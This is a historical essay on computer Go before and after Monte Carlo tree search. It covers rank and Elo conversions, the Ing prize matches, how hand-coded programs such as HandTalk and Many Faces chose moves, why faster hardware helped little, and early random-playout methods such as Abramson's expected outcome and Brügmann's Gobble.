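# Computer Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search

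## Go, its ranks and handicaps, and how a program's strength is measured

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence research on programs that play Go, a two-player board game played in East Asia for well over two thousand years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, when Albert Zobrist wrote one as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. For almost four decades after that, the best programs lost to ordinary club players. In 2006 programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, a way of choosing moves in which the program grows a tree of possible continuations step by step and judges them by playing out large numbers of partly random games. Within two years, programs that used it were winning games against professionals who gave them a handicap. Progress slowed around 2012. Programmers then added neural networks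 trained on the games of strong players, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Processors became much faster over the same years, and the strongest programs ran on larger and larger machines. To determine whether an idea or faster computers raised Go programs to this level, one has to know how strong the programs were in each year and what hardware they ran on. The surviving evidence on both points is rougher than it looks on a graph.

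### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid. The full board has 19 lines each way and 361 points. Learners, and programmers who want quick tests, often use a 9×9 board with 81. Stones do not move, but a player can capture an opposing stone or connected group, and remove it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points ("eyes") is "alive", meaning the opponent can never capture it, because they would have to fill both points at once.

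The game ends when both players pass, and the one with more territory wins. Territory is, roughly, the empty points that a player's living stones surround. Counting the score therefore requires knowing which groups are alive, which is often the hardest thing on the board to work out. Black moves first, so in an even game White receives compensation, called komi, usually between 5½ and 7½ points.

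### Game trees, evaluation and alpha-beta search

Programmers represent the possible continuations of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. From the empty board there are about 16.7 billion sequences of four moves on 19×19 and about 40 million on 9×9. No program can follow every branch to the end of the game, so the classical design stops after a few moves and uses an evaluation function to score the position without playing further. The program then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.

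The program can skip much of this work. Suppose Black is choosing between moves A and B, and the program has found that after A, White's best reply leaves Black 3 points ahead. The first reply it examines after B leaves Black only 2 points ahead. White can therefore hold Black to 2 points or less after B, so the program can reject B without examining the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta search, is standard in chess. It chooses the same move as a full search, and when the program examines good moves first, it needs to look at only about the square root of the number of positions in the full tree.

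Even in that best case, each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by the square root of the number of legal moves. In chess, with about 35 legal moves, the factor is about 6. In Go on the full board, where 300 legal moves is normal for much of the game, it is about 17. If processors double in speed every two years, a chess program gains one more move of depth in roughly five years and a Go program in roughly eight. In practice, Go programs reduced the work by considering only a few candidate moves, at the risk of leaving out the right one.

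The evaluation function was the worse obstacle. In chess, counting the pieces gives a usable estimate of a position. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur, played White against The Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs in the world, and gave it a 29-stone handicap. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes how he killed a large black group late in the game. The group had two areas that each looked good for an eye, but a hidden dependency linked them. An evaluation function that checks the two areas separately will count the group as alive, and searching deeper helps little if the search relies on the same faulty evaluation.

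Nick Wedd, the webmaster of computer-go.info, kept the fullest public list of games between people and Go programs. He judged that from about 2000 to 2006 extra processor power had little effect on Go programs, while chess programs could use it to search deeper with alpha-beta. This is an experienced observer's opinion, not a measurement.

### Ranks, handicaps and Elo ratings

Go's handicap system, in which the weaker player places extra stones before White's first move, is an old and convenient measure of strength. Ranks are based on it. On KGS, an online server where people and programs play rated games, amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. Professional associations award separate dan ranks, also from 1 to 9. According to KGS's *Rating System*, the difference between two amateur ranks is a good guide to the fair handicap. There is no rank zero,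 so a 2 dan is four ranks above a 3 kyu, and four stones should give the two an equal game.

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures strength by results instead. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 76%. Equal ratings give 50%. The formula can also be used to calculate a rating difference from results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) interprets published experiments as showing that, in the middle of the range, a Go program wins roughly 65% of its games against the same program with half the computing power. This corresponds to a difference of a little over 100 points.

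Handicap stones are hard to convert into Elo points. *Rating System Math*, from the Go server KGS, gives a formula of the same form as Elo's, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in rank multiplied by a constant k, and each handicap stone lowers White's rank by one. The server's administrators concede there that k changes with the players' strength and that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear. In the forum thread *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, uPWarrior complained that between a 7 dan and a 2 dan, the expected result moves from 50% to 79% when the handicap goes from five stones to six, which would make the sixth stone worth about 230 Elo points. Another member found the figures believable but asked where they came from.

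A test by David Fotland, the programmer of Many Faces, implies a rather different value. In *Gifu Exhibition game*, Fotland (2005) reported that his newest version had beaten the previous one in 85% of 40 games, and he estimated the improvement at about two stones. An 85% score corresponds to a difference of about 300 Elo points, or 150 per stone. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* describes the conversions used by the American and European Go associations as very unrealistic. Gains measured in stones or Elo points are therefore best left in their original units unless there is a good reason to convert.

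### Where the figures come from

Estimates of how strong Go programs were rest on prize matches, KGS ranks, ratings from a server reserved for programs, and tournaments.

The Ing Foundation in Taiwan organized the prize matches and sponsored a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program could then play three Taiwanese trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about 6 dan in European terms. The foundation offered prizes at a series of handicaps, from 17 stones down to an even match, and for most of them the program had to win two games out of three. The prizes rose from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars at 17 stones to 40 million for beating a top professional on even terms. These matches tested programs against strong human players under fixed conditions, but for most of the record the handicap fell in steps of two stones, so smaller improvements would not show.

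A KGS rank is based on far more games. The server takes a player's ranked 19×19 games from the last 180 days, excluding any with a handicap above six stones, and finds the rank that makes the actual wins and losses most probable, giving older games less weight. A player whose only counted games are a win against a 9 kyu and a loss to a 1 kyu gets a rank of 5 kyu with a question mark, because any rank from 8 to 2 kyu would fit nearly as well. The question mark disappears after a few more close games. Because the opponents are mostly people, a program's KGS rank places it directly on the human scale.

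CGOS, the Computer Go Server, accepts only programs. According to computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots*, it automatically pairs its entrants, runs the games and rates the programs, at first only on the 9×9 board and later also on 19×19. Its Elo ratings need a fixed reference point, and the instructions in the server's published code (yssaya, *CGOS*) set one by entering the program GNU Go at a rating of 1800. A CGOS rating therefore measures a program's strength relative to GNU Go, possibly through results against a long chain of other programs, and does not by itself establish the program's human rank.

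Tournaments between programs are older than either server, and computer-go.info lists them from 1984. Their results show which program was best in a given year but not how much it had improved on the previous year's winner, because the table would look the same if every entrant gained two stones. An informal contest, *The Computer Go Ladder*, partly addressed this by recording how many stones each program could give to the one below it. Some tournaments also had few entrants. Müller's tables in *Computer Go Tournament Results* show four at the North American championship of 1999 and three in 2000. Müller also noticed that programs of the late 1990s tended to play quiet games against each other, surrounding territory with little fighting, and thought that this style hid much of the difficulty of Go.

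### Wedd's conversion rules

Programs have played people of different strengths at different handicaps. To put these matches on one graph, Wedd used a common scale, described in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He assumed that a stone is worth the same at every level, that one amateur grade equals one stone, and that one professional grade equals a third of a stone. A professional 1 dan counts as amateur 6⅓ dan, so a professional 9 dan counts as amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½.

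A handicap is worth half a stone less than the number of stones placed. In an even game, White receives komi because Black moves first. In a handicap game White normally gets none, so with two stones on the board and White to move, Black is ahead by one and a half moves, not two. The server Pandanet counts the same way. In its table, three stones without normal komi equal 2.5 ranks, and nine equal 8.5.

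Wedd uses the Ing match of November 1997 as an example. HandTalk, a Chinese program by Chen Zhixing and then the strongest, received 11 stones from each of three trainees and won two of the three games. Eleven stones count as 10½ grades. If each trainee is taken to be 6 dan, six grades down is 1 kyu and ten grades down is 5 kyu, so the program's strength is halfway between 5 and 6 kyu. Wedd rounds this to 6 kyu. On his graph he marks any strength more than one stone above or below that level as slightly improbable, basing the upper limit on the trainees' one win and the lower limit on their two losses.

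Two wins out of three are weak evidence for such a narrow limit. If a stone is worth 150 Elo points, as in Fotland's test, a program one stone weaker than the handicap implies wins about 30% of its games, and it wins at least two games out of three in about one match in five.

### What weakens the data

Wedd listed several faults in his own data, starting with differences in hardware. His graph plots programs running on laptops alongside programs running on supercomputers. In August 2008 MoGo, an early Monte Carlo program, beat the professional 8 dan Myungwan Kim with nine stones, running on 800 computers of four cores each. Four weeks later Crazy Stone, another early Monte Carlo program, beat the professional 4 dan Kaori Aoba with eight stones on a machine with eight cores. By the conversion rules, both wins suggest a strength of about 1 kyu or 1 dan, a third of a stone apart, although MoGo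 had 400 times as many cores. These are single games by two different programs, so they don't show that the extra cores were useless, but plotting both results on one curve hides the difference in hardware. The hardware entries are also not always reliable. For AlphaGo's match of October 2015 against the European champion Fan Hui, Wedd gives 176 graphics processors on one page and 48 on another.

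Ranks also mean different things in different places. The British Go Association places the KGS scale slightly below the European one, close to the American one and rather above the Japanese, so a Japanese 1 kyu may be weaker than a KGS 1 kyu. Fotland encountered this difference in October 2005, when Many Faces beat a 13-year-old Japanese 1 kyu by 3½ points at an exhibition in Gifu, Japan. He guessed that the boy would rank as 3 or 4 kyu on Pandanet's server, and added that the boy had been nervous on stage, had avoided fights and had answered almost every move in the endgame. He wrote that the win did not make Many Faces a 1 kyu, because its opening and early middle game were much weaker than that. One correspondent was puzzled by the win because a reviewer who also claimed to be 1 kyu had beaten the previous version while giving it nine stones.

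Fotland states that the Gifu game was even, but Wedd's list gives it a handicap of 15 stones and the boy's rank as "about 6d?". Under the rules, Wedd's entry puts Many Faces at about 9½ kyu, while an even game puts it at 1 kyu, or 3 to 4 kyu after Fotland's correction. These estimates are up to eight grades apart. The 15 stones may have come from a 2001 match between Many Faces and a Korean trainee, which Fotland also reported.

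There is little evidence to check such estimates against for the years before KGS. Grace reports Fotland's warning that the early figures are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Curves of program strength for the 1980s and 1990s are largely guesses by well-informed programmers. The way handicaps were counted also caused confusion. The Ing Foundation described them in "moves" rather than stones, and the list on Fotland's site, Smart Games, shows HandTalk winning the prize for ten moves in 1997, which refers to the match with 11 stones.

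The most serious problem is that people learn a program's weaknesses. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* describes two games between Go4++, the winner of the 1999 Ing tournament, and Liao Xingwen, a six-year-old Chinese boy whom the association put at 4 dan in European terms. At first Liao took the program's odd moves for traps. Once he saw they were just bad, he grew confident and won by 54½ points. In the next game he gave the program a nine-stone handicap and won by seven points. The association thought 8 kyu a reasonable rank for Go4++, but warned that people's results against any program improve rapidly as they find its mistakes.

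Jean-loup Gailly, a middling amateur of 5 kyu, carried this much further, spending many games investigating how to exploit HandTalk. The largest handicap he managed to give it is not certain, but 17 stones is better supported than 20. Wedd's introduction says 20, but his table lists 17 against HandTalk in July 1998 and 20 against a different program, Go++, that February, so the introduction has probably mixed up the two. Müller's collection in *Computer Go Game Records* includes Gailly's wins against HandTalk at 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points. Gailly played the version on sale to the public, which may have been weaker than the one that played for the Ing prize, but Wedd thought his practice mattered more. He reckoned that somebody who keeps playing one program can improve his results by nine stones or more.

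With Wedd's rules applied to the games of those two years, the spread is very large.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones given | Winner | Program's strength by Wedd's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | HandTalk | Janice Kim, professional 1 dan | 25 | Kim | below about 19 kyu |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | three trainees, about 6 dan | 11 | HandTalk, 2 of 3 | about 5½ kyu |
| July 1998 | HandTalk, commercial version | Gailly, 5 kyu | 17 | Gailly | below about 21½ kyu |
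| August 1998 | Many Faces | Müller, 6 dan | 29 | Müller | below about 23½ kyu |
| November 1998 | Many Faces | three trainees, about 6 dan | 9 | the trainees, 3–0 | below about 3½ kyu |

No program gained 13 grades between July and November 1997. Kim won by only a few points, and she may have known better than the trainees how to complicate the game on a board full of black stones. It is also doubtful that 25 stones are worth 24½ grades, since KGS's administrators do not trust their own formula beyond a few stones. Wedd's graph avoids some of the conflict by leaving out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, but this removes Kim's and Müller's games, two of those in which programs looked worst.

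The choice affects how much programs appear to have improved after 2006. The Monte Carlo programs of 2008 were four or five grades stronger than the program in the 1997 prize match, but about twenty grades stronger if measured from the games of Müller and Gailly. Wedd considered his warning less relevant from 2008 on, because the random element in Monte Carlo programs makes it hard to lead one into repeating a blunder. Even so, when MoGo played in Taiwan in February 2009, every opponent who both won and lost games against it lost the first and won the rest. Part of the apparent jump when Monte Carlo methods arrived may be that the new programs were harder to exploit. That is a real gain in strength, but the older prize matches would hardly have shown it because the opponents were inexperienced.

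### Hardware, programs, and gains that need both

Gains from faster hardware and gains from better software require different tests. Testers measure the effect of speed by having a program play against itself with more time or more processors on one side, as in the 65% figure above. They measure the effect of better software by playing a new program against an older one on equal machines. Fotland's 40 games are a test of this kind, provided that both versions had the same hardware. Gains that appear only when a new program runs on a fast machine are harder to attribute to either one.

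An invented example shows why those cases cause trouble. Suppose an old program gains one stone from a faster machine, a new program on the slow machine is two stones better than the old one, and the new program on the fast machine is six stones better. Counting the faster machine first credits hardware with one stone and the program with five, while counting the program first credits it with two and hardware with four. Three of the six stones appear only when the new program runs on the faster machine, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two causes. Grace's general method, which subtracts the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress, works well only where this shared part is small. Wedd's history suggests that it was not small in Go, since more processors did little for the programs of 2000 to 2006 but became useful again after the new search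 method arrived.

Hardware can also affect a program's strength before a match begins, so two programs that play on identical laptops may have had very unequal amounts of computing behind them. Playing compute is the computing power that a program uses to choose its moves in a game, and research compute is what its developers use beforehand to test, tune or train it. Match records sometimes give the playing compute but almost never the research compute, yet testing alone can take a great deal of computing. An improvement of 20 Elo points raises a program's share of wins from 50% to about 52.9%, and it takes more than a thousand games to bring the margin of error down to that difference. Fotland could manage with 40 games because his new version was so much stronger. A programmer who wants to collect many small gains needs machines that play all day. CGOS met part of that need, and SourceForge's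 *CGOS* page gives its purpose as testing programs on the 9×9 board and rating them.

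## Programs built on hand-written Go knowledge, up to 2006

For almost forty years, the strongest Go programs chose their moves by rules written by their programmers, who had usually thought for a long time about their own play. Between 1968 and 1997, programs built this way improved from beating an absolute beginner to playing at about 5 kyu under the conditions of the Ing matches. After that, the same methods brought little visible progress, although processors kept getting faster.

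### From influence to groups and patterns

Albert Zobrist's program, part of a thesis that the Chess Programming Wiki dates to 1970, estimated control of the board with an influence function. Each stone added a value to the points around it, positive for black and negative for white, and the value shrank with distance. The sign of the total at each point indicated which side was likely to control it. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) credits this program with the first win over a human player.

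Most later programs kept an influence function, though their programmers never agreed on a formula. In Ken Chen's Go Intellect, a stone's influence halves with every step away from it. In Fotland's Many Faces of Go, it is inversely proportional to distance. If an empty point has three black stones four steps away and one white stone two steps away, the halving rule gives Black 3/16 and White 1/4, so the point leans to White. The inverse-distance rule gives Black 3/4 and White 1/2, so it leans to Black.

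Influence alone also doesn't distinguish doomed stones from healthy ones. Interim.2, which Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began work on in 1972, represented the board as groups and analyzed each one. According to the British Go Association, it beat a 22 kyu player, and its look-ahead was limited to particular goals instead of covering the full board. Wilcox's next program, Nemesis, won the 1984 Usenix tournament and became the first program to enter a Go tournament for people.

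Goliath, by the Dutch programmer Mark Boon, relied heavily on patterns, which are small arrangements of stones with a suggested move attached. Boon encoded 5×5 areas of the board as 32-bit strings so the computer could compare them with stored patterns quickly. Goliath won the Ing tournament in 1989, 1990 and 1991. HandTalk won it four times between 1993 and 1997, Many Faces in 1998 and Michael Reiss's Go4++ (later Go++) in 1999. GNU Go, which appeared in 1989 as the first open-source Go program, won the full-board event at the Computer Olympiad in 2003 and again in May 2006.

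Most of the leading programmers kept their algorithms secret. Outsiders know about HandTalk and Go4++ largely from a few papers and the programmers' remarks to colleagues.

### How such a program chose a move

No two programs were identical, but Bouzy and Cazenave outline how most of them worked, with the most detail on Bouzy's own program, Indigo.

The program began by finding the groups. The rules of Go join only stones that touch along a line, but players also treat stones as one group when the opponent cannot separate them. For each pair of neighbouring clusters, the program ran two small searches, one with Black moving first and one with White. If the owner could connect either way, the program merged the clusters. If the result depended on who moved first, it recorded the link as unsettled. Go4++ gave each link a probability instead. Good patterns made these searches much smaller. In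 one example, proving that two stones connect took 31 positions with simple rules and 7 with better ones.

It then estimated how many eyes each group could make. For small enclosed spaces, programmers hard-coded the shapes that every player learns, such as that four empty points in a row are enough for two eyes but four in a square are not. For larger spaces they used rough measures. One published rule estimated at most one eye if the boundary of the space was shorter than 6, and at least two if it was longer than 10.

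The program combined the eye spaces with a small calculation. Suppose a group has one certain eye and two further spaces, each of which yields an eye only if the owner plays there first. If the opponent plays in one, the owner answers in the other, so the group gets its second eye whoever moves first. The calculation is fast because the program never has to place a stone on the board, but it assumes that no single move affects both spaces.

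A group without two eyes may still survive by running into open space, joining a friendly group or capturing a neighbour, so Indigo declared a group dead only when all of these failed. To judge a race between two weak groups, it compared their liberties, the empty points next to them that the opponent must fill to capture. After declaring a group dead, it switched the stones to the other colour, merged them with the groups around them and started the analysis again, since one group's death can decide whether another lives.

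After judging the groups, a program could estimate territory. Müller's program Explorer, described in *Counting the Score*, used pattern matching to find lines between stones, or between a stone and the edge, that fence off an area, and classed each fenced area as safe, potential or threatened. A point of safe territory counted fully for its owner, a point close to one side's stones counted for less, and points between the two sides counted for nothing. The sum of these values, with komi, was the evaluation of the position.

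To find a move, a program set goals, such as attacking a weak group, defending one of its own or enlarging a territory, and used patterns and rules to propose moves for each. Go Intellect had about 20 such move generators. It combined their recommendations into one value per move, using weights that changed with the state of the game, and a checking routine threw out obvious errors. When one candidate scored well above the others, Go Intellect played it without further search. Otherwise it looked ahead on the full board, but only among the best candidates.

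Programs differed most in this last step. HandTalk considered about four moves at the full-board level and searched very little. Go4++ tried about 40, evaluated the position after each and played the highest-scoring move. Many Faces had separate searches for capturing stones, connecting them, making an eye and killing or saving a group. Its full-board search mainly followed moves that settled weak groups.

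In chess, a search calls the evaluation function at the end of each line. In these Go programs, the evaluation function itself had to run dozens of small searches before it could return a number, which made it slow. Many early programs never computed a full-board evaluation and played whichever move their rules rated highest. Müller gives two reasons for this. Evaluation was so slow that the computers of the time could not have evaluated enough positions for any look-ahead, and the evaluations were of poor quality.

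### The Ing prizes and the slowdown after 1997

The prize matches are the only long series of games from this period in which leading programs played strong players under roughly constant conditions. The website computer-go.info lists these full-board matches.

| Year | Program | Opponents | Stones given | Program's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 17 | 0–1 |
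| 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 17 | 3–0, prize |
| 1991 | Goliath | the same | 15 | 0–3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 15 | 1–2 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | three top youth players | 15 | 0–3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2–1, prize |
| 1995 | HandTalk | the same | 13 | 2–1, prize |
| 1996 | HandTalk | three young players | 11 | 0–3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | three trainees | 11 | 2–1, prize |
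| 1998 | Many Faces | three trainees | 9 | 0–3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | three trainees | 9 | 0–3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | three trainees | 9 | 0–3 |

By Wedd's conversion rules, Goliath's two results in 1991 put it at 11 or 12 kyu, and HandTalk's win in 1997 put it between 5 and 6 kyu, a gain of about six grades in six years. By the same rules, HandTalk's loss to 3 dans in 1993 would make it weaker than Goliath was in 1991, but it is more likely that the listed ranks do not share one scale.

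Nine losses in a row at nine stones are stronger evidence than any single match. A program whose correct handicap was nine stones would win half its games and lose nine in a row only about once in 500 tries. If a stone is worth 150 Elo points, as in Fotland's test, a program one stone weaker would lose all nine about 4% of the time, and a program two stones weaker about 23% of the time. The results therefore fit best with programs no stronger than the HandTalk of 1997. However, three different programs played these games, and none of them was HandTalk. Smart Games shows that HandTalk finished fourth in the 1998 Ing tournament and second in the next two, and only the winner could play for the prize.

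The series stops after 2000, so no comparable test covers the later years of the supposed stagnation. Tournament results suggest little turnover among the top programs. A version of HandTalk won the Computer Olympiad in 2005, twelve years after HandTalk's first Ing title, and computer-go.info lists KCC Igo, a FOST Cup winner in 1999, as champion of the Gifu Challenge every year from 2003 to 2006. But a program could keep its name while its code changed. In 2005 Fotland put his newest version of Many Faces at two stones above the previous one, which is direct evidence that one program was still improving.

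Gailly, the 5 kyu amateur who had learned to exploit programs, beat Go++ in 1998 while giving it 20 stones, and lost to it in 2003 while giving it nine. Taken literally, these results mean that Go++ improved from below 24½ kyu to above 13½ kyu against the same person. They are harder to interpret because they are two single games with uncertain dates, and Gailly may have been out of practice by the second. But they suggest that Reiss had fixed some of the faults that a patient opponent could exploit, an improvement that the Ing matches could hardly have shown. The record is better described as a slowdown than as stagnation.

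### What a doubling of speed was worth

The usual explanation for the slowdown starts from the number of legal moves. Programmers measure search depth in ply, where one ply is one move by one player. If every position has b legal moves, a full search to depth d examines about b^d positions. A computer that is twice as fast therefore reaches

log 2 / log b

ply further. A 250-move Go game without captures starts with 361 empty points and ends with 111, so 250 is a reasonable round figure for b. Doubling the speed then adds 0.13 ply to a full search and 0.25 ply to ideal alpha-beta search. In chess, with 35 legal moves, the corresponding gains are 0.2 and 0.39 ply.

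This handicap is too small to explain why extra speed would do almost nothing. Each doubling of speed adds nearly two-thirds as much search depth in Go as in chess. Chess programs kept getting stronger as they searched deeper, so a Go program with a comparable evaluation function should also have improved, only more slowly.

Go programs did not search all 250 moves. With the 40 candidates of Go4++, doubling the computing power adds 0.19 ply to a full search of those candidates, almost as much as in chess. With HandTalk's four, it adds half a ply. A selective program can always search deeper by considering fewer moves, at the risk of leaving out the right one. The number of candidates does not seem to have been decisive, since HandTalk, with a tenth as many, finished ahead of Go4++ in both the FOST Cup and the Ing tournament in 1995, 1996 and 1997.

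The 9×9 board gives better evidence that size alone did not make Go hard for programs. Bouzy and Cazenave compare chess with 9×9 Go using estimates of the number of positions and the size of the tree needed to solve the game. These are about 10^50 and 10^123 for chess, and about 10^40 and 10^85 for 9×9 Go. Although 9×9 Go is simpler by both measures, the best programs were still far weaker than people at it in 2001, four years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Bouzy and Cazenave blame the evaluation function, which is as hard to write for 81 points as for 361, and reject the explanation that programmers had spent much less effort on the small board. They offer no experiment to separate the two explanations, but the programs' main weakness, judging life and death, is present on both boards.

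### Errors that deeper search did not remove

A computer can evaluate a Go position perfectly with almost no knowledge if the players have filled in the board until nothing remains in dispute. It only has to count stones and surrounded points. Human players stop long before that, after about 250 moves on the full board, because they agree on which stones are dead. In Bouzy and Cazenave's experiments, a program playing against itself needed about 720 moves to reach positions that simple counting scores correctly. No tree search could go that deep, so programs had to judge unfinished positions, which required deciding which groups would live.

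Misjudging whether a group of stones will be captured can shift the score by dozens of points. The same error tends to recur after each candidate move and each reply, so comparing moves doesn't reveal it. The search corrects the error only if it reaches the capture.

In a small example from Müller, White has two corner territories, each safe on its own, but Black has a move that threatens to connect to trapped stones in both corners at once. White can stop only one connection and loses the other corner. The sequence is three ply long: the double threat, White's answer and Black's connection. Each doubling of computer speed adds 0.25 ply to an ideal alpha-beta search over all moves, so searching three ply deeper would take twelve doublings, or a computer about 4,000 times as fast. A programmer could instead write a rule that looks for double threats. Müller believed that several strong programs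 had a limited version of such a rule, but he knew of no publication on it. His own 29-stone win over Many Faces depended on a hidden connection of the same kind.

Searching more moves can make such errors worse, because the program plays the move with the highest score and so tends to choose moves that the evaluation function overrates. Suppose 40 candidate moves are equally good, and the evaluation of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The move the program chooses will be overrated by about 11 points on average. If a faster program searches 80 candidates, the average rises to about 12. Real errors are not independent, and real candidates are not equally good, so the effect in an actual program would differ.

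Some good moves barely raise the evaluation. A move that repairs a weakness, for example, adds no territory and may seem to lose some. Müller found that a purely territorial evaluation made a program greedy, so that it spread its stones too thin. Programmers corrected for this with bonuses and penalties for particular types of move, which again depended on hand-written rules. Maximising the score was also a doubtful aim, because a player who is ahead should often defend and accept a smaller win, while one who is behind has to gamble. In its loss to Müller, Many Faces kept fighting a stronger opponent when slow, safe moves might have preserved its enormous lead.

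Faster processors could improve the local searches, but a lack of knowledge also partly limited these. Thomas Wolf's GoTools, which solved only life-and-death problems, could handle positions at amateur 5 dan level and found an error in a published collection. It worked only when stones completely enclosed the group and no more than 13 empty points remained. Without pruning, a fourteenth point multiplies the possible orders of play by 14, so searching them in the same time takes nearly four doublings of processor speed. Groups in real games are seldom enclosed, and their survival depends on escape routes and the strength of their neighbours. Bouzy and Cazenave considered the programs' inability to solve these open problems the major obstacle in computer Go.

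Adding rules by hand got harder as programs grew. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) wrote that knowledge-based programs were very difficult to improve and that a hand-written move generator is always incomplete and contains errors. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a new rule changes the balance among the existing ones. Reusing search results could also cause errors. Bouzy doubled Indigo's speed on the full board by keeping the result of a local search until somebody played in the area it depended on, but if a programmer drew that area too small, the program kept outdated results and soon played erratically. Even in the deciding game of the 1999 Ing tournament, Goemate, HandTalk's successor, lost more than ten points partly because of a retreat that Müller's commentary in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* attributes to a programming bug.

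### Did processors matter between 2000 and 2006?

Jon Diamond, who wrote a Go program in London in 1973 and later became president of the British Go Association, agreed with Wedd that extra processor power had little effect in these years. Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, wrote that processors were still doubling in speed every two years in 2006 but that this "did not help", because the best programs' algorithms scaled badly, if at all. He wrote that programs were still improving, though more slowly. His history is a compilation that lists computer-go.info among its sources, so it may repeat Wedd's opinion and should not count as independent support. Diamond cites no match in which one program played itself at several speeds.

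The structure of the programs makes a weaker form of the claim plausible. A program like HandTalk, which chose among four moves with little search, had few ways to use extra time. Go4++ could have used it to evaluate more candidates or search a second ply, with the risks just described. Speed still had some effect, because faster local searches settle more captures and connections correctly. Bouzy and Cazenave thought brute-force global search hopeless at any speed, but they called a program's speed of paramount importance for tactical search. Hardware had probably mattered more in earlier years, when, according to Müller, computers were too slow for look-ahead with a full-board evaluation. Programs then needed both better hardware and better knowledge, since a territory estimate is of little use to a program too slow to compute it for several candidate moves.

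GNU Go, whose code is public, is the obvious candidate for a direct test of this kind.

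## Random games without a search tree, 1990 to 2005

Tree search could not reach the end of a Go game, where simple counting gives the score. A computer can reach the end in a fraction of a second, however, if both sides move at random. Programmers call such a random finish a playout. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging many random trials.

### Abramson's expected outcome

In *Expected-outcome* (1990), Bruce Abramson defined the proper value of a position as the average result of the games that would follow if both sides moved at random. He had worked out the idea three years earlier, as a doctoral student at Columbia University. If V is the result of one possible ending and P is the probability that random play reaches it, the value of the position is the sum of P × V over all endings. P depends on the number of moves available at each step. If reaching an ending requires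 one particular move out of three and then one out of two, P is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. A program can estimate the sum by playing a sample of random games and averaging their results.

Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, gave two reasons for assuming random play. A program calls its evaluation function where its search stops, and it has no information about what happens after that. They also thought that a strong position was probably easier to win than a weak one for any player, including a random one. They thought experiments would have to show whether the idea was useful.

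Abramson tested random sampling on tic-tac-toe, Othello and chess. In Othello, the sampler's opponent was a standard function that added up expert-assigned weights for different kinds of square, and neither side looked ahead. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (Abramson, 1987) reports results for two versions of the sampler. The weaker one took at most 256 samples to evaluate a position and usually needed between one and ten minutes per move, while the expert's function never needed more than two seconds. It won 189 games, lost 191 and drew 20. The stronger one took up to 1,024 samples, used a stricter test of when to stop, and ran about a tenth as fast. It won 48 games out of 50.

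Ten times as much computing had turned an even match into a lopsided one. Abramson thought this took too much computing to be practical, so he used the samples to tune the weights of a fast, conventional evaluation function, which then played as well as the versions tuned by experts.

### Brügmann's Gobble

The first Go program built on random games was Gobble, which Bernd Brügmann described in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). He was then a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich and a 13 kyu player. He based his method on simulated annealing, which imitates the cooling of metals. A metal's atoms have time to settle into a regular, low-energy crystal if it cools slowly, but get stuck in a disorderly arrangement if it cools quickly. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to a candidate solution. It keeps every improvement and some changes for the worse, but fewer of these as a "temperature"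 setting falls. Accepting worse solutions early on lets it escape from solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Annealing works well for problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where a small change to the route changes its length only slightly. In Go, however, changing one of Black's moves may change White's best answers to all the later ones, so two similar sequences can have unrelated values. Brügmann therefore gave up on finding the exact sequence and had the program rank the board's points by how urgent it was to occupy them.

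Gobble kept one such list for each side. In a random game, both sides played down their lists, skipping illegal moves, except that a few per cent of moves were chosen completely at random to avoid endless loops. The program then scored the final board, updated the average result of every move played, and sorted the lists by these averages. Before the next game it went down each list and swapped neighbouring moves with probability p, so a move slid down at least n places with probability pⁿ. The program lowered p steadily to zero, ran a few last games without swaps, and played the move at the top of its list. Its only Go knowledge beyond the rules was a ban on filling in its own eyes, without which no group would ever live.

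A move's average included every game in which that player was the first to occupy the point, whether on move 5 or move 50. Bouzy and Helmstetter later called this all-moves-as-first, and it returned after 2006 inside tree search under the name RAVE. A random game on the 9×9 board fills nearly every point, so each game adds a result to the averages of nearly all the moves. In a test of 10,000 games on the empty board, moves near the centre averaged about 5 points for Black and moves at the edge averaged much less, which agrees with what beginners learn on a 9×9 board. The four corners are the same move by symmetry, but their averages were 0.9, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.5. Brügmann estimated the error at about 0.6 points.

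Gobble ran on a PC with a 286 processor, already slow in 1993, and took about a minute to play several hundred games. Its simpler version chose a move after 500 to 1,000 games. A second version usually played 400 games to find the four best moves, then 400 more after each of those, for a total of 2,000.

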